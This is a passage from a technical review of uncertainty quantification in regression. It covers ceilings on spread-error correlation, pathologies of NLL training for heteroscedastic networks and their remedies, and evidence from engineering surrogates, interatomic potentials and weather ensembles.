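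They also compared the ensemble with a simple statistical rule that predicts the error from the size of the rainfall forecast. The rule did slightly better at short lead times. An ensemble close to its ceiling may therefore add little to what a method requiring much less computation provides.

A model can also get closer to its ceiling because the ceiling has dropped. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) studied temperature forecasts for the western United States and forecasts of the Brahmaputra's flow. Statistical correction after the forecast could make the relationship between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it lost some of the information in the varying spread. Anyone who reports the ratio to the ceiling should therefore also report c or C.

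### Averaging can bring the correlation near 1

The ceilings apply to individual predictions. If a tester sorts the predictions by variance, groups them into bins of k and correlates each bin's variance with its mean squared error, much of the chance in the errors averages out. When the variances within each bin are nearly equal, an honest model's correlation is about

1 / √(1 + (2/k)(1 + 1/C²)).

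When C is 1, a perfectly honest model's correlation is 0.45 for single predictions, 0.85 for bins of 10 and 0.98 for bins of 100. In Hopson and colleagues' rainfall data, the binned correlation of the simulated perfect model was also close to 1 at every lead time. But a correlation calculated from only a few bins is uncertain. Once they allowed for sampling error, the range for the real forecasts overlapped with the ranges for both the perfect model and a model without skill.

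A high binned correlation doesn't show that σ is useful for individual decisions, either. If the variances differ by only 10% (C = 0.1), an honest model has a correlation of 0.07 for single predictions but 0.91 for bins of 1,000.

Some studies average without using bins. *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* (2026) studies a model that predicts wear across a part's surface during polishing. For each orientation of the part, it averages the uncertainty over the whole surface and compares that average with R², a measure of accuracy. The Spearman correlations are −0.77 and −0.82 for two components of the wear, negative because accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) blurs the maps of uncertainty and error before correlating them, to suppress noise in single pixels.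 Both choices are reasonable for finding bad orientations or bad regions of an image, but the resulting coefficients should not be ranked with pointwise ones.

### Other error shapes move the ceiling

The 3 in the first formula is the average of Z⁴ for a Gaussian. For errors with another shape, scaled to the same variance, the upper limit is 1/√K, where K is the average of Z⁴ for that shape. The limit is 0.75 for errors spread evenly over an interval and 0.41 for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With still heavier tails, K can be infinite, and the correlation in a sample then depends mostly on its few largest errors. The limit for the correlation between σ and absolute error changes less, to 0.87 for the even spread and 0.71 for the Laplace distribution, which is a reason to prefer this correlation when some errors are very large.

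At the other extreme, if every error were exactly one σ in size, both correlations would be 1. A coefficient above the Gaussian ceiling therefore doesn't prove that a model is exceptionally honest. Pickering and Sapsis's overconfident ensemble had a correlation of 0.69, which is above that ceiling. Either its errors did not behave like independent Gaussian draws scaled by σ, or the sample exceeded the ceiling by chance.

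### Is rank correlation unsuitable?

The Spearman correlation also has a ceiling below 1, though there is no equally simple formula for it. Pernot generated 1,000 Gaussian errors from known values of σ, so the variances were correct by construction, and found a rank correlation of 0.49. He notes that published machine-learning models in chemistry have values between 0.2 and 0.65. We can't judge these values without knowing how much σ varies, because an honest model whose σ varies by less than 20% of its mean could score 0.2.

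Some papers nevertheless treat a correlation of 1 as the target. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes a value of 1 as perfect agreement and higher values as better. Dai and colleagues expect uncertainty and error to be monotonically related in a well-calibrated model. This relationship holds for the expected error at each σ, but not for individual errors.

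Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using Spearman correlation to evaluate uncertainty at all. Part of their case is a synthetic data set whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.4·|cos(1.5πx)|, for x between −1 and 1. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.028 for the distribution that generated the data. If that were correct, rank correlation would fail to detect a strong and perfectly known relationship.

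Taking logarithms makes the claim easy to check. The logarithm of the absolute error is log σ + log |Z|, and because the two terms are independent, their variances add. If x is spread evenly over its range, |cos(1.5πx)| runs through exactly three full cycles, and the variance of log σ is π²/12, or about 0.82. The factor 0.4 only shifts log σ by a constant. The variance of log |Z| is π²/8, or about 1.23. The correlation between log σ and the logarithm of the absolute error is therefore

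√[(π²/12) / (π²/12 + π²/8)] = √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

This is a Pearson correlation of logarithms. The Spearman correlation for the same noise is about 0.54, with a sampling error of roughly 0.03 for the 1,000 test points, so the reported 0.028 does not fit the stated set-up. It would not fit even if 0.4·|cos(1.5πx)| were the variance instead of the standard deviation, because the correlation of the logarithms would still be 0.38. As another check, Pernot's synthetic data have nearly the same relative variation of σ (0.51, against 0.48 here) and gave a rank correlation of 0.49.

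The paper's AUSE values also conflict with its reported correlations. The generating distribution had a much better AUSE on these data than on the data with constant noise, so σ clearly helped to rank the errors. The conflict is larger for the data with two branches, where the deep ensemble had a nearly perfect AUSE but a reported Spearman correlation of −0.042. Because the errors there vary widely in size, σ must rank them almost exactly to produce such an AUSE, and the Spearman correlation would then be close to 1.

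Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues observed that the coefficient was often large in small test sets and shrank to zero as the sets grew. They attribute this to inputs with similar σ but very different errors. Such inputs do lower the correlation, but only to its true value of about 0.54, which the estimate should approach as the test set grows. A coefficient that shrinks to zero is typical of two unrelated lists. One possible cause is that the calculation lost the pairing between each σ and its error, though the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

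A better reason to be careful with rank correlation is that it ignores the size of σ. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) warns that a model can score well even if its uncertainties are low where its errors are high, provided the order is right. Pernot concludes that a correlation of zero can reveal a problem when σ varies, but that a positive correlation is not evidence of calibration. In *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, Jewson (2004) altogether rejects the correlation between spread and error as a measure of how much information the spread contains.

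Tuning a model to maximize the correlation is riskier still. In *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, Scher and Messori (2020) created ensembles by several methods, including adding random noise to a network's input. The noise level that gave the highest correlation between spread and error was ten times the level that gave the most accurate average forecast. Choosing settings to maximize correlation made both the root mean squared error and the CRPS markedly worse. Their networks also had correlations similar to those of a conventional weather model whose errors were much smaller.

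## What makes variance follow error, and what breaks the link?

The ceilings on correlation apply to a model whose variances are already correct. To be correct, they must cover two separate reasons why a prediction can be wrong. Let f(x) be the true mean of the target for an input x, and μ(x) the prediction of a trained model. A new observation equals f(x) plus noise, so its residual is the noise plus f(x) − μ(x). Because the noise averages zero, squaring the residual and averaging over the noise gives

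expected squared error = noise variance + (f(x) − μ(x))².

For a single trained model, the bias and variance terms of the usual decomposition combine into one term, the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

Expected squared error is the noise variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. A predictive variance that leaves out either term can rank predictions in the wrong order. Suppose input A has a noise variance of 1 and a prediction 3 away from the true mean, while input B has a noise variance of 4 and a prediction equal to the true mean. The expected squared errors are 10 and 4, but a model that estimates only the noise gives variances of 1 and 4, so it wrongly ranks B as riskier. If the squared distance were 9 at both inputs, the ranking would be right, but both variances would be too small by 9.

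A variance learned from residuals can include both noise in the data and the network's own error, because residuals include both. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They trained it once on clean images of handwritten digits and once on the same images with noise added inside a rectangular patch, whose angle depended on the digit. Even for the clean images, the network predicted some variance, mainly along the edges of the digits, where compression loses detail. Subtracting these variances from those of the network trained on noisy images recovered the patches. The variance output of a two-output network estimates the total error, including the network's own mistakes, although many papers call it "aleatoric".

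### Mistakes that ensemble members share

A deep ensemble's variance leaves out errors that all its members share, so it can be much smaller than the expected squared error. Suppose the true mean is 10 and the noise variance is 1. Five networks predict 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, and each outputs the correct noise variance of 1. The variance of their predictions is 0.02, so the ensemble's predictive variance is 1.02. Its mean prediction is 7, which is 3 below the true mean, so the expected squared error is 1 + 9 = 10.

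For any ensemble, the members' average squared distance from the true mean equals the ensemble mean's squared distance from it plus the disagreement. In the example, 9.02 = 9 + 0.02. Disagreement is therefore the part of the members' error that averaging removes. It is a good guide to the remaining error only if the two rise and fall together across inputs.

How closely their sizes match depends on how much error the members share. Let s² be the average squared distance of a single member from the true mean. Let ρ be the average product of two different members' signed distances, divided by s². For M members, the averages are

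- remaining squared distance: s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]
- disagreement: s² (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M)

If five members make unrelated mistakes (ρ = 0), their disagreement is four times the squared distance between their average prediction and the true mean. The two are equal at ρ = 0.375. At ρ = 0.9, the disagreement is less than one eleventh of the squared distance, and even an unlimited number of members would only raise it to one ninth. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, noted that deep ensembles and dropout both produce correlated networks, with an unclear effect on the uncertainty. The formulas show that the disagreement can be too large or too small, depending on ρ. Calculating ρ requires the true mean, so the predictions alone are not enough.

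Ensembles without learned variances also leave out the noise, which can make σ far too small. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error to predict the release year of songs, and used the variance of the five predictions as the total predictive variance. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the true values contained only 20%. If the residuals were Gaussian and every σ were too small by the same factor, that factor would be about five. A deep ensemble with learned variances had nearly correct coverage on the same data.

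More accurate predictions don't always come with better variance estimates. On a protein dataset, five networks trained on squared error, with their disagreement used as the variance, had a slightly lower root mean squared error than a deep ensemble with learned variances (4.49 against 4.71), but their negative log-likelihood was much worse (41 against 2.8). With ten networks it was still 26. On simulated ship-propulsion data, disagreement alone did as well as learned variances, probably because these data contain very little noise.

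### When training treats a poor fit as noise

Learned variances depend on the residuals that remain during training, and the NLL affects those residuals. Networks learn by following the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with each output. For one training example, the gradients are

∂NLL/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂NLL/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴).

Each training step moves the predicted mean towards the observed value and the predicted variance towards the squared residual. If two examples have the same residual but predicted variances of 1 and 100, the gradient on the mean is 100 times smaller for the second. With squared error as the loss, the two gradients would be equal.

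This weighting makes sense when the predicted variance reflects noise, since a noisy observation contains less information about the mean. Sluijterman and colleagues explain that accounting for the noise variance gives a more precise estimate of the mean. Early in training, however, many residuals are large because the network has not yet learned the pattern. The predicted variance grows to match these residuals, those examples lose influence on the mean, and the network may never learn it.

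The effect gets stronger as the variance adapts. Once each variance equals the squared residual, the loss gradient with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude 0.1 for an example with a residual of 10, and 10 for an example with a residual of 0.1. With squared error, the example with the larger residual would instead have the larger gradient, by a factor of a hundred.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how severe this can be. They trained a network on a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised its predicted variance to match the residuals. Errors above and below the line balanced, so little pushed the network away from it. The network then began to fit the curve from the left,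 and its predicted variance fell there. It still had not fitted the whole curve after 10 million updates, whereas a network trained on squared error had fitted it after 100,000.

The training stalled because examples in the unfitted part of the sine wave had too little weight. A flat line through the wave has an average squared error of 0.08, while the noise variance is 0.0001, so by a rough calculation an example in the unfitted part has about 1/800 of the weight of one in the fitted part.

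The same problem appeared in a model that predicts how an object will slide after a push. Training with the NLL left a long tail of examples with large errors. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important examples in the dataset because they captured physical interactions. The root mean squared error was 0.019 with the NLL, compared with 0.007 for training on squared error.

A second explanation, from Sluijterman and colleagues, is that the loss can have several local minima. In their example, 100 values come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and another 100 from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model can give each group its own variance but must use a single mean for both. The loss has one minimum with the mean near 2, where the variances are about 0.25 for the first group and 9 for the second, and another with the mean near 5, where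 they are about 9.25 and 0.01.

At both minima, each variance matches the mean squared error of its group, so treating a poor fit as noise doesn't necessarily break the link between variance and error. In the unfitted part of the sine wave, too, the variance is large where the errors are large. But treating a poor fit as noise makes predictions less accurate, and a reader may mistake the variance for noise that no model could remove.

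### When a close fit makes the variance too small

Fitting the training data too closely breaks the link. Even ordinary linear regression has smaller residuals on its training data than on new data, because it partly fits the noise. With 100 examples, 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 0.8 on the training data and 1.2 on new observations at the same inputs. A variance learned from the training residuals would therefore be a third too small.

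A large neural network can fit every training example almost exactly. When the residual is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), which is positive, so each training step makes the variance smaller. The gradient grows as the variance shrinks, so the variance shrinks faster. Every tenfold reduction in variance lowers the loss by another 1.15, so the loss has no lower bound.

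A variance fitted to the training residuals can be too small for new data. If the squared residuals average 0.01 in training and 1 on new data, a network that learns a variance of 0.01 has an expected NLL of about 48 on the new data (leaving out the constant). The correct variance of 1 would give an NLL of 0.5.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in practice. The networks were trained on 110,000 small molecules from the QM9 dataset to predict ten properties. For one property, the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, training with NLL gave a test NLL of 281. Multiplying all the variances by a single constant, fitted on held-out data, lowered it to −1.94.

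On tabular data, the same correction changed the NLL much less, from 0.68 to 0.55 for house prices and from 3.43 to 3.38 for songs. The paper suggests that these networks stopped training before they could fit every example. This supports the explanation that the collapse comes from the close fit and not from the loss alone.

Variances can also be too small when the network predicts the mean well and has not memorised the data. Detlefsen and colleagues trained a two-output network on noisy points along a curve, and its mean was almost perfect but its variance was far too low. They point out that one observation cannot determine both a mean and a variance, so a region with enough data to learn the mean may not have enough to learn the variance.

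They also used more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, which provide a good estimate of the true variance for each day of the year. An ordinary two-output network and dropout severely underestimated this variance, while a deep ensemble and a Gaussian process came much closer. Their method did best. It never updates the mean and the variance at the same time, and it trains on batches of neighbouring examples so that each batch contains information about the local variance. It also averages over a range of plausible variances instead of learning one value. The method had the best log-likelihood (the NLL with its sign reversed) on ten of 13 benchmark datasets.

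### Changing how examples affect the mean

The simplest remedy for a poorly fitted mean is a warm-up, in which the network learns the mean while the variance stays constant. Nix and Weigend recommended this in 1994, but many later users left it out. Sluijterman and colleagues repeated the sine experiment with a warm-up and fitted the mean well, though the variance seemed slightly overfitted. They found no substantial difference between freezing the mean after the warm-up and continuing to train both outputs.

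Seitzer and colleagues proposed a loss called β-NLL, which multiplies each example's NLL by σ^(2β). The training procedure treats this factor as a fixed weight, so the network can't reduce the loss by changing it. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2−2β).

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and β = 1 gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. With β = 0.5, an example with a variance of 100 gets a tenth of the weight in fitting the mean that an example with a variance of 1 gets, instead of a hundredth. If a group of examples shares one variance, its best value is still their mean squared residual.

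With β = 0.5, the network fitted the sine wave easily. On a task of predicting how a robot arm would move an object, the root mean squared error fell by about 40% and the log-likelihood rose from 18.7 to 24.7. Results were mixed on 12 benchmark datasets from the public UCI repository. The error halved on a dataset about building energy use, from 2.25 to 1.12, but nearly doubled on one about yachts, from 1.22 to 2.35. Training on squared error alone gave the lowest error, or was statistically tied for it, on all 12.

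Stirn and colleagues object that these tests did not check the calibration of the variance. Their own method, faithful heteroscedastic regression, removes the variance from the gradient for the mean and stops the variance output from influencing the layers that the two outputs share. The mean therefore learns exactly as it would without a variance output. They prove this by showing that, with the same starting point and random choices, every update to the mean and the shared layers is identical to an update under squared error.

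On 11 UCI datasets, the method matched the accuracy of the model trained only on the mean, as the proof implies. Ordinary NLL training was often much less accurate, and on a ship propulsion dataset its root mean squared error was more than 20 times as large.

The evidence for better variances is weaker. Stirn and colleagues report that their method had the best calibration, or tied for it, on eight of the 11 datasets, but this count excludes models with significantly less accurate means. In a direct comparison, ordinary NLL training had lower calibration error, which measures coverage, on five of the 11. A model's variances can match its errors even when its mean is poor, so a more accurate mean doesn't automatically improve calibration.

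Faithful training is also limited because the shared layers learn only what helps predict the mean. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with a target whose mean depends on one feature and whose noise depends on another. A network that learns only the mean need not retain the second feature, so a variance output attached to its last layer may lack the information needed to predict the noise. In their tests on four energy properties of molecules, faithful training had a worse average NLL than using the same variance for every molecule.

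### Regularising the mean and the variance separately

Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data, usually by penalising large weights. Most two-output networks apply the same penalty to the mean and the variance. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that this makes little sense, since one may be smoother than the other. If the noise is constant, for example, the variance is flat even when the mean follows a complicated curve.

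One test of separate penalties on the mean and variance used a quadratic curve with noise that increased away from the centre, and no warm-up. The penalty on the mean stayed at 0.1. When the variance penalty was also 0.1, the network missed the change in the noise. At 0.04, it learned both the mean and the variance. At 0.01, it raised the variance on one side instead of learning the curve there, and with no variance penalty, it failed to learn the mean at all. A stronger penalty on the variance than on the mean also solved the sine problem.

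Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped the effects of the two penalties systematically. They used separate networks for the mean and the variance, with weights θ and φ, and minimised

ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²].

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of fitting the data relative to the penalties, and γ sets how much of the total penalty falls on the mean. (This ρ is unrelated to the one for shared error.) The result is a phase diagram, similar to the diagrams that show when water is ice, liquid or vapour. It has five regions:

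| Regularisation | Mean | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the variance | Flat | Adapts to the residuals |
| Too weak on the mean | Fits every training point | Nearly zero |
| Enough on the mean, too weak on the variance | Does not overfit | Equals the size of each training residual |
| Balanced | Follows the pattern | Follows the noise |

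The diagram contains two kinds of overfitting. In one, the mean fits every training point and σ collapses toward zero. In the other, a variance network with too little regularisation fits the individual residuals, so σ correlates perfectly with absolute error on the training data. That correlation is not evidence that σ tracks error on new data.

Small changes in the penalties can move a network abruptly from one region to another. To show that this behaviour does not depend on a particular architecture, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised their slopes. They proved that the resulting problem has no solution without regularisation. When they solved it numerically with different penalties, they got a similar diagram of the regions.

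They propose searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which should always cross the balanced region. With 20 possible values for each setting, this takes 20 training runs instead of 400. On a climate dataset, the mean squared error was 0.29, compared with 0.49 for β-NLL.

Some of the other comparisons are less informative. On the yacht dataset, β-NLL had a mean squared error of 340, although always predicting the average would give about 1. Stirn and colleagues obtained about 0.0005 with β-NLL on the same dataset and scale, so the 340 evidently comes from a baseline that failed to train. The search also scores σ by its squared difference from the absolute residual. For Gaussian noise, this squared difference is smallest on average when σ is 0.80 times its correct value, so the search favours variances that are too small.

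### Fitting the variance after the mean

Jordahn and colleagues question whether regularising the mean suits large networks, which can keep improving on new data after fitting every training example. Tuning the penalties may also require too many training runs. Their method instead trains a network on squared error, freezes it, and learns the variance from held-out examples. Because the network has not fitted these examples, its residuals on them have a realistic size.

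The variance model takes its input from inside the frozen network. Each layer l turns the input x into a list of numbers z_l(x), called a representation. For each layer, the method learns a set of weights w_l and calculates

σ_l²(x) = softplus(w_l · z_l(x)),

where softplus is a function that keeps the result positive. The weights minimise the NLL on the held-out data. The final predictive distribution is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one per layer, all with the network's original mean. Its variance is the average of the σ_l² values.

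The next table gives the test NLL for some of their experiments (lower is better). All the methods used held-out data to learn or rescale the variance.

| Target | Constant σ | NLL | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of highest occupied orbital | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy of molecule at absolute zero | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
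| Polarisability of molecule | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Fitting the variance after training the mean was usually as good as training the two together, and sometimes much better. It did worse on polarisability, where the frozen network's mean was less accurate, and on house prices. On one of the energy properties, 200 held-out examples were enough for it to beat the other methods. It also works for models that would take too much compute to retrain. For UMA, a model trained on 100 million molecules, it improved the NLL from 0.29 with a constant σ to −1.36.

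The intermediate layers were important. For the internal energy in the table, a variance model using only the last layer had an average NLL of −0.84, compared with −3.37 for one using the best intermediate layer. The last layer usually contained the necessary information, but a weighted sum could not extract it. A small neural network closed the gap on ten of 13 targets, but it was very sensitive to regularisation and sometimes failed badly.

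### Which failures remained

Jordahn and colleagues still observed variances close to zero after ordinary training on molecules and photographs. These variances often kept their order despite being so small, which is why multiplying them by a constant could help so much. But with faithful training, the molecules with the smallest variances sometimes had larger errors than the rest. On four energy properties, only the method that fitted the variance afterwards produced variances that clearly differed between molecules.

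One paper did not find the poor mean predictions that earlier papers had described for training on negative log-likelihood (NLL). Compared with training on squared error, NLL training gave an average error about 5% lower for the energy of the highest occupied orbital and about 4% higher for the internal energy. The paper suggests that earlier researchers may have stopped training when the NLL on validation data was lowest. The validation NLL starts to worsen once the predicted variances become too small, which can happen before the network has finished learning the mean.

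Early stopping can't explain the poor fit in the sine experiment, because the mean was still poor after 10 million updates. Network size may explain more of the disagreement. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to fit the sine wave better, and the networks in the 2026 experiments were large enough to fit almost all their training data. If a network fits every training example, it has no region to treat as noise, but almost no residuals remain for learning the variance.

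## How well does variance track error on familiar data?

Engineers, chemists and weather forecasters all compare predictive variance with actual error, usually starting with test cases from the same source as the training data. On this familiar data, higher variance usually goes with larger error, but the variance is often much too large or too small.

### Cars in the wind and in a crash

In computer-aided engineering (CAE), engineers can avoid some slow physical simulations by training a neural network to predict their results. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues tested how well such networks estimate their own uncertainty. They trained networks on simulated airflow around 3,252 cars with a sloping "fastback" rear, then tested them on 100 other fastbacks. At each point on a car's surface, the networks predict the air pressure and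 three components of friction.

The study compares σ from three sources. One model replaces the network's last layer with Gaussian processes and learns a variance for the remaining errors. The dropout model makes 20 passes per car, and the ensemble has five networks without variance outputs.

| Method | Spearman correlation of σ and error | Root mean square of residual/σ | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage after rescaling |
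|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.73 | 1.25 | 90% | 95% |
| Dropout | 0.56 | 4.27 | 51% | 95% |
| Ensemble | 0.55 | 3.05 | 68% | 95% |

The dropout model's errors were about 4.3 times its σ, but σ still ranked them usefully. Spearman correlation depends only on order, so multiplying every σ by 4.3 would correct the intervals without changing the ranking. Tangsali and colleagues did almost exactly this, using 100 more fastbacks to fit one factor for each predicted quantity. The factors for dropout were between 3.6 and 5.0, and coverage on the test cars rose to 95%.

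The dropout and ensemble variances were too small because they measure only disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members. The simulations contain no random noise, but the networks still miss some details of the airflow, and much of that error is the same across passes or members. The Gaussian process model accounts for this error with the extra variance it learns. Without the extra variance, its average σ would be less than a tenth as large.

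How much dropout underestimates its error depends on the data. On simulated aircraft wing sections at familiar angles, its errors were only 1.18 times its σ, but its relative error was more than twice that of an ordinary network.

The correlations in the table compare points on the same car and then average over cars. They show that σ helps locate where on a car the prediction is poor, which is easier than identifying the cars the network predicts poorly. By a rough calculation, a well-calibrated model would reach a correlation of about 0.7 if σ typically varied by a factor of three either way across a car's surface. Tangsali and colleagues also ranked whole cars by their average σ for pressure. Discarding the most uncertain cars reduced the error of the rest only modestly.

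Good variances at single points also don't guarantee a good variance for their sum. A car's drag is the sum of pressure and friction over its whole surface, so independent errors at different points would mostly cancel. Calculating drag separately for each of the five networks gave a σ 15 to 22 times as large as assuming independent errors did, because each network's deviations tend to be in the same direction over large areas. For dropout the factor was only 1.1. Neither calculation gave a consistently larger σ for cars with larger drag errors.

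In a harder test from the same study, the networks had to predict how the front of a car deforms over 125 milliseconds of a crash, using 150 simulations that differ in the thickness of 33 parts. On seven held-out simulations, the Spearman correlation was 0.35 for dropout and 0.21 for the Gaussian process. These values are pooled over all points and times, so they are not directly comparable with the ones for airflow.

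After rescaling, coverage looked good at 185 points near the driver and passenger. The 95% intervals contained 93% of the true values for the Gaussian process and 98% for dropout. But σ was no higher for the two designs with the largest errors than for the other five. The Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large in those two designs, with the same σ. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large, with a smaller σ. Both designs lay within the range of thicknesses used in training, so unfamiliar inputs are not an obvious explanation. This comparison covers only seven designs, however.

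### Molecules and materials

Pernot quotes rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.65 for machine learning in chemistry, taken from work by Tynes and colleagues. This range is more a description of typical results than a standard for good ones.

Much of the later evidence concerns interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles*, asked whether one network could replace an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of five with three cheaper methods:

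- a two-output network trained with the NLL
- evidential regression, in which a network outputs a distribution over possible means and variances
- a Gaussian mixture fitted to the network's internal representations of the training data, which treats unusual representations as uncertain

In Tan and colleagues' tests on ten small organic molecules, the training and test examples came from the same simulations. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, with the cutoff at the median error. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen example with an above-median error has a higher uncertainty than one with a below-median error, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages were 0.86 for evidential regression, 0.84 for the two-output network, 0.79 for the ensemble and 0.75 for the Gaussian mixture.

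No method was best on every measure, and the ranking also changed on other data. The ensemble was the most accurate but took about five times as long to train. The two-output network ranked its errors well but had the largest errors on average. Evidential regression's uncertainties spanned eight orders of magnitude, and its lead did not extend to calibration.

Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, studied how training affects the variance of ensembles whose members share every layer except the last. For energies, such an ensemble needs little more compute than a single network. The members train together, with the variance of their predictions in the NLL, so the shared layers can learn whatever helps to predict the error. The alternative is to train one network on squared error, then use a form of Laplace approximation, which calculates a variance from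 how much the last layer's weights could change without spoiling the fit.

Their score, the relative log-likelihood, is

(NLL of the model − NLL of a constant σ) / (NLL of an oracle − NLL of a constant σ).

The constant σ is the root mean squared error of the test set, and the oracle sets each σ equal to the actual error. A model no better than a constant scores 0%, and a negative score means it is worse. As with AUSE, the oracle is out of reach for an honest model. If the errors are Gaussian and every σ is correct, the expected score is

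D / (D + 0.635), where D = ½ ln(mean of σ²) − mean of ln σ.

D is zero when σ is constant and grows as σ varies more. A regressor with accurate σ values, half of them 1 °C and half 2 °C as in the ten temperature forecasts, would score only 15%. The scores below are therefore best compared within a row, where the target is the same. All include rescaling on held-out data.

| Material | Energy, variance calculated afterwards | Energy, NLL on energies | Forces, NLL on energies | Forces, NLL on energies and forces |
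|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small peptide | −1.5% | 4.7% | 11.2% | 36.8% |
| Water | 22.5% | 49.8% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Barium titanate | 41.5% | 73.8% | 45.1% | 69.3% |
| Ionic liquid | −77.5% | 64.8% | −41.6% | 59.6% |
| Carbon | −16.4% | 31.7% | −9.4% | 5.4% |

Training with the NLL improved the energy variances for all five materials, and adding the forces to the NLL improved the force variances for all five. The ionic liquid shows why. Some of its test structures had very low density and large errors, but the network trained on squared error represented them almost exactly like ordinary structures, so its last layer could not give them a larger variance. Retraining only that layer with the NLL lowered the score to −138%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 66%.

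For forces in the ionic liquid, training with the NLL on energies only made σ far too small for boron and fluorine atoms but about right for the others, so no common factor could correct both groups. Including the forces in the NLL removed the difference, but with 32 members it made each pass through the training data about 3 to 17 times slower, depending on the network. Schäfer and colleagues found that training with the NLL on energies only, then briefly retraining the whole model on both energies and forces, gave nearly the same quality and cut training time by up to 96%. However, improving the force variances sometimes lowered the energy score. For barium titanate, it fell from 73.8% to 21.4% when the NLL included the forces.

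Training data also affects how well variance tracks error. Approximate molecular energies take less computation than accurate ones, so chemists can calculate many more of them. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* compares ensembles of ten two-output networks trained on 5,000 accurate energies with ensembles that first learned from 50,000 approximate ones. On new arrangements of familiar molecules, this pretraining raised the Spearman correlation between total variance and squared error from 0.377 to 0.500. In a separate experiment limited to low-energy arrangements, the correlation rose from 0.315 to 0.457.

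Calibration changed much less. A version of ENCE that compares variances instead of their square roots fell from 0.40 to 0.34 in the first experiment and from 0.44 to 0.43 in the second. The higher correlations are useful for ranking predictions, but they don't prove that the predicted variances came closer to the true error variances, because pretraining may also have made σ vary more and so raised the highest correlation that accurate variances could reach.

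After the switch to the accurate energies, the ranking by total variance recovered with further training, but the calibration of the total variance got steadily worse. The networks fit their 5,000 training examples more and more closely, and the variances they learned shrank with the training residuals. On new examples, the calibration error of these learned variances grew about a hundredfold over 100 passes through the data. The main comparison uses the versions with the best validation NLL, which came from the first three passes.

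The paper also derives a way to trace such overconfidence to its source. Averaging the members' predictions removes the part of their squared error due to disagreement. Suppose the members' squared errors average 4 and their disagreement is 1. The average prediction then has a squared error of 3. If each member correctly predicts a variance of 4, the ensemble's total variance is 4 + 1 = 5, which exceeds the squared error of 3 by twice the disagreement. The total variance of an ensemble of calibrated members is therefore too large, if anything. If an ensemble's total variance is too small, the variances its members predict must be too small for their own errors.

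### Weather forecasts

Forecasters usually check the size of an ensemble's spread with the spread-skill ratio. For M members, it is

√((M + 1)/M) · √(mean ensemble variance) / RMSE,

where RMSE is the root mean squared error of the ensemble's average forecast, and each ensemble variance divides the sum of squared deviations by M − 1. The first factor corrects for the size of the ensemble. If the members and the true value are independent draws from a distribution with variance V, the average of M members has a variance of V/M. Its expected squared distance from the true value is then V + V/M, slightly more than V. The correction is 10% for 5 members and 1% for 50. A ratio below 1 means that the spread is too small on average.

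A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the spread identifies bad forecasts. Suppose the root mean squared error is 1 °C on calm days and 3 °C on stormy days, and the two are equally common. A large ensemble with a spread of 1 °C on calm days and 3 °C on stormy days has a ratio of 1. So does one with a spread of 2.24 °C every day, since 2.24² is about 5, the average of 1 and 9. An ensemble with the spreads reversed, 3 °C on calm days and 1 °C on stormy days, also has a ratio of 1.

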